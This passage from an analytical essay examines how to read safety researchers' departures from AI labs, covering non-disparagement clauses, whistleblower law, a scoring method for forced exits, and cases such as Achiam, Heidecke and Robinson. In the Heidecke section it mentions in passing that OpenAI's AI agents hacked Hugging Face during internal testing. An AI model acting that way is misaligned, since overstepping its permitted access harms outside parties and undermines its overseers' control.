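Anthropic's clauses became public a few weeks later. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on the same forum that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied these terms to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June 2024 because they conflicted with its mission. He added that Anthropic would not enforce the old agreements against people who raised concerns about safety.

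He also wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". A forum user replied to McCandlish that the agreements they knew of were perfectly clear, since they expressly forbade the signer to mention the clause. McCandlish then explained that Anthropic did not deny having offered secret agreements. He said it was now allowing everyone to talk about having signed one, though it would still honour mutual agreements.

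Anthropic had used secret clauses too, but they seem to have put much less pressure on leavers. A leaver who refused one would have lost severance pay, which companies mostly offer to people they are letting go. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic's San Francisco office to take another job would often have had no severance agreement to sign.

At least some Google DeepMind staff in London have the clause against criticism in their employment contracts, so they can't avoid it by refusing to sign an exit agreement. The clause became public through Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who worked on making electricity grids more efficient. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She then criticised the company publicly, although her contract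 forbade it for life. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been ready for Google to fire her for her activism, but that "being sued by Google is different".

After she spoke out, other British employees checked their contracts and found similar clauses, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Some of them, then, had forgotten they were under a lifelong restriction. Such a clause can explain a leaver's silence only if the leaver knew about it.

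In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company does not enforce the restriction against people who have left. Google has also removed it from contracts for new hires. *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that existing staff want it struck from their contracts as well, because they think executives' assurances leave them uncertain about what they can say in public. An employee quoted by Wilkins argued that even if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people". The assurance should make criticism easier from now on, but it doesn't show what people who left London before November 2026 thought they were risking.

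Meta has gone to arbitration to enforce a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025, after Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at the company, published a critical memoir, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it. The clause was in the severance agreement she signed in 2017. She did not work on AI safety, and her case doesn't show what Meta's AI researchers sign, but it shows that fear of enforcement can be reasonable. Until someone leaving Meta or Elon Musk's xAI says what they signed, a reader shouldn't assume either that they are free to criticise or that they are gagged.

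### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect reports to an authority, so they don't cover a departing researcher who explains their resignation in a post on X.

Whistleblowers filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Their letter of 1 July 2024 came from "one or more anonymous and confidential" people, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists four alleged violations: OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations, staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, they had to keep the agreements secret, and they had to give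 up the rewards that Congress provides for whistleblowers.

All four allegations in the SEC complaint concern employees' dealings with the government. If the SEC had upheld them all, OpenAI would have had to let its staff talk to officials, but it could still have forbidden them to criticise it in a newspaper. The SEC would not confirm receiving a complaint, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024). In August 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked Altman in a letter whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms from its agreements, and how often employees had asked for permission to inform federal authorities.

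The older laws also protect only some kinds of complaint. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A researcher who thinks her company is testing a dangerous model too hastily may have nothing illegal to report.

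California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fixes this. It protects employees of frontier AI developers who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. But it covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over them or over the problem. The law would usually protect a safety researcher who made such a report, but not one who explained publicly why she left.

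Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress in 2025. It would forbid retaliation against current and former AI workers who report dangers to regulators, Congress or a superior. Such protections were still proposals in August 2026. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged lawmakers to expand them.

| Rule | Report to an authority | Public explanation |
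|---|---|---|
| SEC whistleblower rules | Protected, for possible securities violations | Not protected |
| California's SB 53 | Protected, for safety staff who report catastrophic risks | Not protected |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Would be protected | Not protected in the 2025 text |
| California's limits on separation agreements | Protected, for unlawful acts at work | Protected, but only for unlawful acts at work |
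| British whistleblowing law | Protected, for certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger | Protected only under stricter conditions |

Only the laws in the last two rows help a leaver who wants to speak in public. California does not let an employer use an exit agreement to hide unlawful acts at work, such as harassment. In Britain, a contract can't prevent a disclosure that the whistleblowing law protects, but someone who goes to the press must meet stricter tests than someone who goes to a regulator. Neither law would clearly protect a researcher who wrote, "I'm leaving because we spend too little on safety."

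Even someone with legal protection has to prove that the employer punished them for speaking. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that the concerns she had raised had nothing to do with it. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation discourages everyone who still works there from speaking up.

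### Costs that no contract mentions

A researcher who has never signed a non-disparagement clause may still have good reasons to keep quiet, such as confidentiality. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's case, one forum user observed that people who have signed NDAs often don't feel able to work out what they're allowed to say, so they say almost nothing about the company. A leaver can avoid the legal risk by making only a general complaint, but readers may then dismiss it as vague. She usually can't point to public evidence instead. Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the public currently finds out only as much about safety incidents as the labs choose to reveal.

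Someone who has left but still holds equity loses money if their criticism lowers the company's value. Until the company lists on a stock market, they may also depend on its goodwill for a chance to sell. After a listing, they can sell to anyone, as a former Google employee can with Google shares, but insiders usually have to wait some months first. A researcher who leaves shortly before a listing therefore has an unusually strong reason to be polite, even if her exit papers don't forbid criticism.

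A leaver may also have personal reasons not to criticise the company. Most of her friends may work there, and a public attack on its safety record can sound like an attack on the people responsible for it. She may need a reference from the manager she would be criticising. The field is also small. Weng returned to OpenAI less than two years after leaving, which might have been harder if she had denounced the company when she left.

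The leaver may also keep quiet because she still hopes to influence the company. Liguori said she believed in "infighting from the inside" and tried it before she resigned. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner described fighting Google's Pentagon deal from within before he went public. A leaver who still has allies at the company may worry that managers will treat those allies as disloyal if she criticises it. She may think talking privately to a former colleague will do more good than a post that the company has to rebut.

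Recent events have probably strengthened that worry. *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and that they warned their firing could discourage staff from raising concerns and from working with independent experts. But the three gave that warning publicly after losing their jobs, which is also evidence that former OpenAI staff can now criticise the company.

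### Rewards for criticism

Leavers also have reasons to criticise. A safety researcher who leaves in protest can expect interviews, invitations and a public role that someone who leaves for family reasons will not get. TIME credited Kokotajlo's choice with fuelling a wider conversation about AI safety and corporate responsibility. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts about AI, and his reputation for refusing to sign has probably helped it find readers.

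Signing a non-disparagement agreement can also hurt a researcher's standing in the AI safety community. In the thread that simeon_c started, one participant argued that anyone who had signed one with a major AI company should probably not hold a leadership position in AI safety, especially in policy. Others thought that too harsh for ordinary confidentiality agreements. Still, a researcher who hopes to work in advocacy has some reason to show independence from a former employer, and an obvious way is to criticise it.

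A rival employer may also welcome the criticism. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to support Musk's side in his lawsuit against the company, with a brief accusing it of abandoning its non-profit roots (Fortune, 2025). At least one of them, who faulted Altman's honesty, was working at Anthropic by then. He may have been sincere, and his complaint may explain why he moved. Still, a reader who discounts praise from OpenAI shareholders should also discount, at least a little, criticism from shareholders in its competitors.

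These rewards rarely match what Kokotajlo put at risk, and most researchers in 2024 had a financial reason to stay silent. OpenAI's standard exit papers no longer contain the clause, so someone who leaves in protest now risks less than Kokotajlo did and can expect roughly the same attention.

### What a clause can and cannot explain

A non-disparagement clause can explain why a leaver said nothing critical, or why she gave only the benign reasons when she had others too. Someone who is leaving because she wants to run her own group and is tired of fighting for computing time can safely mention only the first reason.

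But the terms Piper described didn't require anyone to praise OpenAI or deny a dispute. Leike's first message when he resigned was "I resigned", which would have satisfied even the strictest clause. Sutskever, who resigned the same week, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence that was "both safe and beneficial". The terms can't explain that statement, though they could have kept him from expressing doubts.

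An employer and a senior leaver sometimes negotiate the wording of an announcement, and the leaver may agree to include a compliment or a denial. A clause that bars criticism, and must itself be kept secret, can also make it awkward to refuse to answer. If a journalist asks a former employee whether she left over safety, "I can't discuss that" sounds like a yes, and explaining why she can't discuss it breaks the agreement. A flat "no" is then the easiest reply, even if it is false. So a volunteered denial from someone who was free to say nothing deserves more trust than one given in answer to a reporter's question.

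Before reading anything into a leaver's silence, it helps to establish a few facts:

- When and where the person left. A silence at OpenAI in 2023 is much less informative than one in 2026, and a London contract may differ from a Californian one.
- Whether they have said that they are free to criticise, or the company has released them by name.
- Whether they knew about any clause that applied to them.
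- Whether they still hold shares, and who decides when they can sell.
- Whether they have criticised the company on any other subject. If they have, a general gag is unlikely to explain their silence on safety.
- Whether explaining the dispute would have meant revealing confidential information.

The public record answers only some of these questions for Schulman. He announced his exit about two and a half months after OpenAI said it was dropping the clause from its standard papers, so he probably didn't have to sign one, although as a co-founder he could have had a separate mutual agreement. He presumably still held shares that he could sell only when OpenAI allowed it, which could explain why he did not mention the company's leaders or its releases. It doesn't explain his praise of OpenAI's investment in alignment well, because he could have protected his shares just as well by leaving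 the subject out.

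## Whether the job changed before the person left

Without relying on the researcher's account, outsiders can often find out whether the company dissolved her team, gave her a new boss or handed her duties to someone else before she left, and whether she left at short notice with nobody ready to replace her. But companies reorganise often and people resign often, so a reorganisation and a resignation will sometimes happen close together by coincidence.

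### The Push-out Score

People who follow listed companies have a similar problem with chief executives, who seldom admit that a board forced them out. exechange's *How to assess the Push-out Score™* describes a method for judging how much pressure a departing executive was under. The rater reads the announcement, any regulatory filing, the biographies of the executive and the successor, and the share price history, then answers nine yes-or-no questions, adding a point for each unfavourable answer. Some of the questions are more useful than others for judging a safety researcher's departure.

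| Criterion | What earns a point | Use for a safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The announcement's form doesn't suit its content | Good |
| Language | The wording shows signs of pressure | Limited, since many researchers write their own farewells |
| Age | The executive's age doesn't fit the move | Very little, since few are near retirement |
| Notice period | The company announces the change late | Some, though two weeks is ordinary for an employee |
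| Tenure | The time in the post is odd | Some, though short stays are common at AI labs |
| Share price | The shares have done badly against a benchmark | None |
| Official reason | The reason is not appropriate or understandable | Good |
| Circumstances | The background to the change is not positive | Good |
| Succession | The succession doesn't suggest continuity | Good |

The points add up to a score between 0 and 9. A score of 10 means the company openly dismissed the executive or the pressure is beyond reasonable doubt. exechange gives no score when an executive dies or leaves because of ill health, or when the company convincingly explains that the reasons had nothing to do with its business and the executive obviously felt no pressure. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business and stepped down in July 2026 citing a long medical recovery, would therefore get no score.

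Most of the nine answers behind the Push-out Score are matters of judgement, although exechange calls the method objective in *Benefits of the Push-out Score™*. The method uses public documents and ignores "people familiar with the matter". But according to the guide, "there are no rigid rules", and a tenure of two years may look appropriate in one case and inappropriate in another, so two careful raters can reach different totals. exechange says it rated more than 1,200 departures of American chief executives in five years, but that doesn't show that the ratings are right. Someone would have to check them against cases in which the truth came out later.

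All nine criteria also carry equal weight, although an implausible reason for leaving is surely stronger evidence than an unusual age. And a rater who leaves out convincingly explained exits has already made the judgment that the score was meant to help with.

The score's main limit when applied to safety researchers is that it measures pressure rather than protest. A sales chief whom the board fires for missing targets gets 10 points, even if they never disagreed over a matter of principle. A researcher who resigns on principle from a secure post, with months of notice and a deputy ready to take over, might get none. A high score suggests that the official account leaves something out, but a reader can't work out from the score what is missing.

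The method also doesn't score the loss of a team and a new reporting line separately, though these are the two changes that matter most to a researcher. Both would presumably come under "circumstances", where together they could add only one point.

### Joshua Achiam's five months as chief futurist

Joshua Achiam spent nine years at OpenAI. He started as an intern in the summer of 2017 and became a full-time safety researcher that December, according to techyes' *Achiam started at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017*. In September 2024, Altman put him in charge of a new mission alignment team, whose task was to promote the company's stated mission of making sure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

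The team lasted about 16 months. In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had closed it in recent weeks and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Achiam would become OpenAI's "chief futurist". According to Data Phoenix, the company described the closure as routine reorganisation in a fast-moving business and said the staff would do similar work in their new roles. It was unclear whether Achiam would have a team again.

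He spoke well of the new job. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'* (Panda, 2026) reported that in February he connected it to the same mission. Testifying later in the trial of Musk's lawsuit, he described his work on AI's effects on society, the economy and security as "my best attempt to have us fulfill the mission of OpenAI".

On 7 July Achiam announced on X that he would leave on the 24th. "There's not a specific reason for me leaving," he wrote. The journalist 秦 (2026) relayed the rest of the message in *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职*. Achiam said that he had been thinking about leaving for a long time and that now felt like the right moment. He added that the world had caught a glimpse of the secret, by which he seems to have meant how powerful AI could become, and that people could now also work for the mission outside a frontier lab.

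He spent most of the message on the past and the future. He wrote that computers could neither talk nor think when he joined, and that they were now solving problems at the frontier of science. He mentioned his family and his two-year-old son. Everything hung in the balance, he wrote, but everything was possible, and wherever he went next he would keep working towards a peaceful and prosperous world alongside his colleagues. He signed off with a dedication to safe AGI. He named no new job, and he doesn't seem to have expanded on his reasons since.

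Achiam denied having "a specific reason" for leaving, which most naturally means that no single reason was decisive. Someone with several reasons, including the loss of his team, could honestly write the same sentence. Achiam did not mention a safety dispute, so he did not deny one.

Several facts support taking him at his word. When he lost the team in February, the obvious time to leave in protest, he accepted another post, praised it under oath and stayed for about five months. His remark about working outside a lab also makes sense given his subject. Technical alignment research often requires access to unreleased models, but much of the research on how AI will affect jobs or national security can be done at a university or a non-profit.

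Achiam was also unusually willing to speak up. He testified that Musk had publicly called him a jackass during a heated argument about AI safety, and that colleagues, including Dario Amodei, thanked him afterwards. In October 2025, after OpenAI's lawyers had sent subpoenas to non-profits that criticised the company, he wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great", and described saying so as "possibly a risk to my whole career". Given that record, the lack of a complaint from him is better evidence that he had none than it would be from a colleague who had never criticised OpenAI in public.

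Achiam may also have been able to afford to leave without a plan. Forlini (2026) reported in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* that OpenAI had recently bought back shares from its staff, and that two former employees said many people had made around $10 million. Nobody has reported whether Achiam sold any shares. But after a payout of that size, someone who has been thinking about leaving for years doesn't need a new employer or a grievance to leave.

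On the other hand, Achiam had lost a team he had led since it began, and he gave up the post he received in exchange after less than six months. His argument about the mission explains why he felt free to leave but not why he wanted to. People also tend to notice how much they could do elsewhere once they have less to do in their current job. He had little to lose by taking a warm tone, and if he still held shares he had reason to be polite, because OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing in early June.

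A Chinese business report, 吕 (2026), *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, went further, calling the chief futurist's post nominal and claiming that Achiam had lost the power to review new products before launch. The article gives no source for this, and Platformer's description of the mission alignment team does not suggest that the team ever had that power. Achiam certainly lost his team, but it is much less clear whether he lost any authority over launches.

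The lack of a successor to Achiam is weaker evidence than it looks. On 8 July OpenAI had not said whether anyone would replace him, but he had announced his exit only the day before, and the company may have created the post with him in mind. Two days later, a headline in 雷峰网's *OpenAI 权力洗牌* paired his departure with the arrival of a White House policy specialist. Achiam had worked with OpenAI's head of global affairs on proposals for regulation, so the newcomer could have taken over part of his work without taking his title.

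Achiam probably meant what he wrote. The five months he stayed and his habit of objecting openly make a hidden protest unlikely. Still, he might well have remained if he had kept the team, and his statement doesn't rule that out.

### What Mark Chen wrote about Johannes Heidecke

In the same week as Achiam's post, Johannes Heidecke told colleagues he was leaving OpenAI, and WIRED broke the news on 10 July. Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. His work included evaluating models for dangerous capabilities, so he was much closer than Achiam to decisions about what OpenAI released.

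The statements quoted in the press about his exit came from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain would be interim head of safety systems under her. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quoted Chen's explanation that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them in shorter cycles, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

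Chen also gave WIRED a statement, in which he thanked Heidecke for his contributions and said that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* mistakenly attributed the quotation to his note to employees. The mistake is small, but the two texts deserve different treatment because colleagues who had watched events unfold would notice a misleading memo, whereas most readers of a press statement can't check it.

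In both texts, Chen explained why OpenAI had reorganised but not why Heidecke was leaving. A hurried reader who finds the departure, the thanks and the case for integration in one short article may think that integration was Heidecke's reason for leaving, or that it was the subject of a quarrel with him. PYMNTS, The Next Web and ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (2026), a Bloomberg report, did not quote Heidecke.

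The reorganisation could have divided safety staff. *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (金融界, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's argument that good safety decisions require an understanding of what a model can do, and good research decisions require an understanding of the effects on safety. A researcher who joins a project at the start can influence how the model is trained, while one who first sees it shortly before launch can do little except object. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation is less independent and has less leverage to delay a product. If Heidecke agreed and left for that reason, his was a safety dispute, because it concerned the authority of the people responsible for safety.

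Heidecke may have left for simpler reasons. Glaese got the new post covering all of research and safety, and someone in his position might resent that even if he approved of the merger. He might have been worn out after two years in a demanding job, or OpenAI might have asked him to go. Gizmodo considered whether talk of coordination was cover for cutting back safety procedures to ship products faster, and concluded that there was no direct evidence for this, which still seems right.

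Forlini pointed out that Heidecke left a few weeks before OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing. The hack could have influenced his resignation only if it happened, and he heard of it, before he gave notice, and the date of the public confirmation doesn't show whether he did. Worries about how OpenAI ran such tests could have influenced him even before the hack, but nobody has reported that he had any.

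So Achiam's and Heidecke's departures need to be read differently, although the press often listed them together. Achiam gave an account that readers can check against his circumstances. Readers have only the circumstances of Heidecke's departure, which fit a protest, a disappointment and an ordinary resignation about equally well.

### When the company speaks for the leaver

Chen avoided commenting on Heidecke's motives. Altman said more about an earlier set of departures. On 25 September 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced her exit on the same day as Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research. Altman wrote on X that the three had made their decisions "independently of each other and amicably". When Fortune (2024) asked OpenAI about Murati's departure, a spokesperson referred the reporter to a post by Altman.

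Altman knew when each of them had told him they were leaving and how those conversations had gone, but he was in a poor position to know what they had said to one another. According to Forlini, Zoph soon took a job at Murati's start-up, so two of the three were colleagues again within months. They may have arranged this only after leaving, and Altman may have repeated in good faith what they told him. But readers had no more reason to trust him about their private conversations than to trust any other outsider.

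"Amicably" was closer to his own experience, though employers who call an exit amicable usually mean only that it was polite. Murati's later testimony that Altman had been "creating chaos" is consistent with a polite parting but hard to reconcile with a friendly one.

Altman also conceded that the exits were abrupt, and passed on Murati's explanation that a slower departure would have leaked. At a company that reporters watch closely, a short notice period may only be an attempt to keep control of the announcement, so it is risky to rely too much on its length.

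An employer is a good source on its own actions, such as when it closed a team or whom it put in charge. When a statement combines such facts with a claim about why the person left, the accurate details about reporting lines can make that claim look better supported than it is.

### Sandhini Agarwal and Chloé Bakalar

Two more departures in the summer of 2026 came with no explanation to assess. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams at OpenAI, left in July. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year without a public announcement, and the *Financial Times* reported her departure on 10 August. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* mentioned both women but gave no reason from either.

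The Tom's Guide headline *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* presented Bakalar's exit as her own decision, and the article counted her among a string of departing safety leaders. She may well have quit, but a quiet exit after less than a year could equally follow a dismissal, an abolished post or a job that suited neither side.

Axios reported a rival explanation for the wider wave of exits from an unnamed source, who said that people saw it as a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". The article was mainly about commercial executives, such as the chief revenue officer, so the source may not have had safety staff in mind. Someone inside the company who favoured the changes would also be likely to describe them that way. Still, a vague farewell may conceal a dismissal for poor performance, which both sides have good reason to keep quiet. A reader who assumes that every unexplained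 exit is a hidden protest will miss those cases.

The same article relayed a WIRED report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. Given that, the merger under Glaese, and the disputed report that OpenAI had closed its preparedness team in July, almost anyone who left a safety job there that summer left during some upheaval.

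### Rosie Campbell's account of losing her team

Rosie Campbell's resignation from OpenAI in late 2024 shows how a departing employee can mention the loss of a team without attacking the company. She joined in mid-2021 and later worked closely with Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team. In October 2024, Brundage resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Campbell then told her colleagues on Slack that she was leaving, and published the message.

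She said she left because, after Brundage's departure and the end of the team, she believed she could pursue safe and beneficial AI more effectively outside OpenAI. She was glad the company had supported research that others neglected, but wrote that she couldn't see a place for herself "to continue doing this kind of work". She said she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts" of the past year, and urged her colleagues to consider that the company's approach to safety might not be enough for the far more powerful systems to come.

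In the terms used for Ines, this is a mixed account. Losing the team was probably decisive, since Campbell could see no way to continue her work, and a more general unease contributed. Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* introduced her as another researcher who had left amid concerns about OpenAI's safety practices. That description is defensible, but readers have to go to her note to learn that she accused nobody and thanked the company for its support.

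Campbell and Achiam both wrote that they could serve the mission from outside. Campbell said which event had persuaded her of this, while Achiam, who had been through a similar event, did not mention it in explaining his exit. It may not have mattered much to him, or he may have seen no point in raising it with a listing approaching and friends still at the company. His silence is slightly more telling because Campbell had shown that an OpenAI researcher could mention a closed team and still sound gracious.

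The scores for these exits use the seven Push-out Score criteria that apply to researchers, leaving out age and share price. A score is a range when the facts on a criterion are missing or a fair judge could decide it either way.

| Criterion | Campbell | Achiam | Heidecke | Bakalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 0 | 0 | 0–1 | 1 |
| Language | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–1 |
| Notice period | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1 |
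| Tenure | 0 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1 |
| Official reason | 0 | 0–1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circumstances | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0–1 |
| Succession | 1 | 0–1 | 1 | 0–1 |
| Total out of 7 | 2–3 | 1–5 | 3–6 | 4–7 |

Campbell, the only one of the four who said that a reorganisation had led her to leave, has one of the lowest totals. Bakalar has the highest, mostly because the public knows so little about her exit. The score treats missing information as unfavourable. That may be reasonable for investors, who want to spot a board that is hiding a dismissal, but it is a serious flaw for anyone trying to work out a researcher's motives. A better approach is to keep the criteria as a list of things to look up, and to count "unknown" separately from "unfavourable".

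### Cause, consequence or coincidence

Suppose Ines's company merges her team into its research division in June and she resigns the same month. The merger may have caused her to resign. Or she may have told her manager in April that she was leaving, and the company then decided not to keep the team without its leader. Or the two events may be unrelated, with managers planning the merger since January and Ines talking to the university since February.

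From outside, all three look the same in June. The announcement dates can't separate them, but some earlier dates could.

| Order of events | Most likely relation |
|---|---|
| Ines learns of the merger, then starts looking for work | The merger contributed to her exit |
| Ines gives notice, then managers draw up the merger | Her exit contributed to the merger |
| Managers plan the merger without knowing she may go, and she accepts the university's offer without knowing of the plan | Coincidence |

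A dispute can also cause both the job change and the departure. If Ines had argued for months that safety staff must be able to stop a release, and her managers settled the argument by putting her team under the head of research, the merger and her resignation would both result from the disagreement, and it would hardly matter which came first.

Most people dislike losing their team, whatever it does. When someone leaves because of a merger, their exit is a safety matter only if they also think the merger left the company less able to handle the risks of its systems.

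Brundage's exit led to the end of AGI Readiness, which then contributed to Campbell's exit. Press lists of "safety departures" and "disbanded teams" can make such linked events look like several independent signs of trouble, when some of them followed from the first.

Heidecke's case is harder because the news of his exit and of the reorganisation came out together. The Next Web's article opens by saying that he was leaving after a restructuring, but its subheading refers to "the reorganisation that follows his exit". Jackson Chen's (2026) *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* describes the exit as part of the reorganisation. To choose between these versions, we would need to know when Heidecke first told Mark Chen that he might leave, and when Mark Chen first offered Glaese the larger job. The choice of an interim successor weakly suggests that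 Heidecke's decision may have come at short notice, since a company that had long planned to replace him would more likely have had a permanent head ready. But he could have made such a decision either before or after the reorganisation was planned.

Only Achiam knows when he first considered leaving OpenAI, though the company might be able to say when he first raised the subject. He said that leaving had been on his mind for a long time. If he was considering it before early 2026, the closure of his team can't have given him the idea, though it may have led him to decide, and he may even have welcomed a job that was easier to leave. If the idea came to him in the spring, the closure is much more likely to have influenced him.

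A resignation soon after a safety team closes is also more likely to be a coincidence than it seems, because OpenAI has closed such teams so often. It closed one in May 2024, one in October 2024 and one in early 2026, and Achiam resigned about five months after the last. About 15 of the roughly 26 months between the first closure and his announcement fell within five months after a closure. A safety researcher who resigned on a random date in that period would therefore have had a better than even chance of leaving within five months after a closure. This should make a reader less suspicious of the timing for most of OpenAI's safety staff, but less so for Achiam, because the team that closed before he left was his own.

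## Comparing calm exits with openly critical ones

Some researchers have left the same companies in the same period and said that safety was the problem. If one of Ines's colleagues resigns and writes that their employer rushes its testing, readers who had believed Ines's statement "I am not leaving over safety" may begin to doubt it. They have some reason to, because the colleague's charge makes it more likely that there was something to object to. But the charge is much weaker evidence that Ines objected, and weaker still that she left for that reason.

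How much readers learn from a colleague's charge depends on how closely it matches Ines's denial. If the colleague worked on her team and describes the release she argued about in March, the charge is directly relevant to her case. A complaint about company culture from someone who left two years later is barely relevant.

### What Leike, Brundage and Robinson objected to

Jan Leike explained his resignation from OpenAI in a thread on X on 17 May 2024, quoted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point". Leike therefore named a dispute, said whom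 it was with, and presented it as decisive. But he ended by telling OpenAI's employees that he believed they could change its culture and that he was counting on them.

Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, was much gentler when he left in October 2024. In a Substack essay, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for artificial general intelligence, and that the world wasn't ready either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. His reasons for leaving were mostly about independence. He wanted to be less biased and to publish more freely, and he said OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too much, although he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write them. He also called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work. Brundage later founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies,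 which is consistent with his essay.

David Robinson's criticism is broader than Leike's. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he helped draft its preparedness framework (its rules for handling dangerous capabilities) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. On 3 October 2026 he published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in *The Atlantic*. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes his central complaint, that OpenAI hurries from launch to launch and is "failing to achieve the level of care" he thinks it needs. He objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear, and wanted standards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

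An OpenAI spokesperson replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". That answers a charge of recklessness better than Robinson's, because a company can hold back some of its models and still work in a way that a nuclear engineer would find alarming.

Robinson agreed with colleagues who left before him that AI companies are not nearly careful enough, but he thought the problem went deeper than particular rules or laws, according to a Chinese account of his essay, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). This makes his essay hard to use as a check on anyone else's statement, since a researcher who says she did not leave over a particular launch has not contradicted him.

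Robinson's essay is most useful when compared with the departure of Johannes Heidecke, whose teams tested the models that Robinson's reports described. Mark Chen's July memo also described faster training and shorter release cycles, so he and Robinson agreed about the pace. Chen concluded that safety work needed better coordination, and Robinson that the company should change how it works. Heidecke must have seen the same pace, but neither account shows which conclusion he drew.

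### Sharma's letter and the October dismissals

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, posted a letter to his colleagues on X in February 2026. He wrote that "the world is in peril", not only from AI and biological weapons but also from a series of connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions, in himself, in society, and within the organisation, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He planned to return to Britain and practise "courageous speech", and perhaps to take a degree in poetry.

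The remark about pressures is a criticism of Anthropic, but Sharma didn't describe any decision he opposed, blamed nobody and applied the same criticism to himself. By the competitor test, it is mostly not about Anthropic, since he would expect these pressures almost anywhere. His letter therefore doesn't belong with the openly critical ones, but it doesn't belong with Schulman's either, because he didn't deny having a dispute. Reporters who listed it among resignations in protest made it sound more specific than it was, and summarizing it as "left to write poetry" leaves out the remark about pressures.

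Letters like his have become common enough to joke about. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote a parody in which someone leaving an AI company has stared into endless night, urges everybody to be kind, and is off to study philosophy, according to 虎嗅网's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the recent exits.

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the beginning of October 2026, should be considered separately because they did not choose to leave. They had no motive for leaving to examine, and the dispute is about why OpenAI dismissed them.

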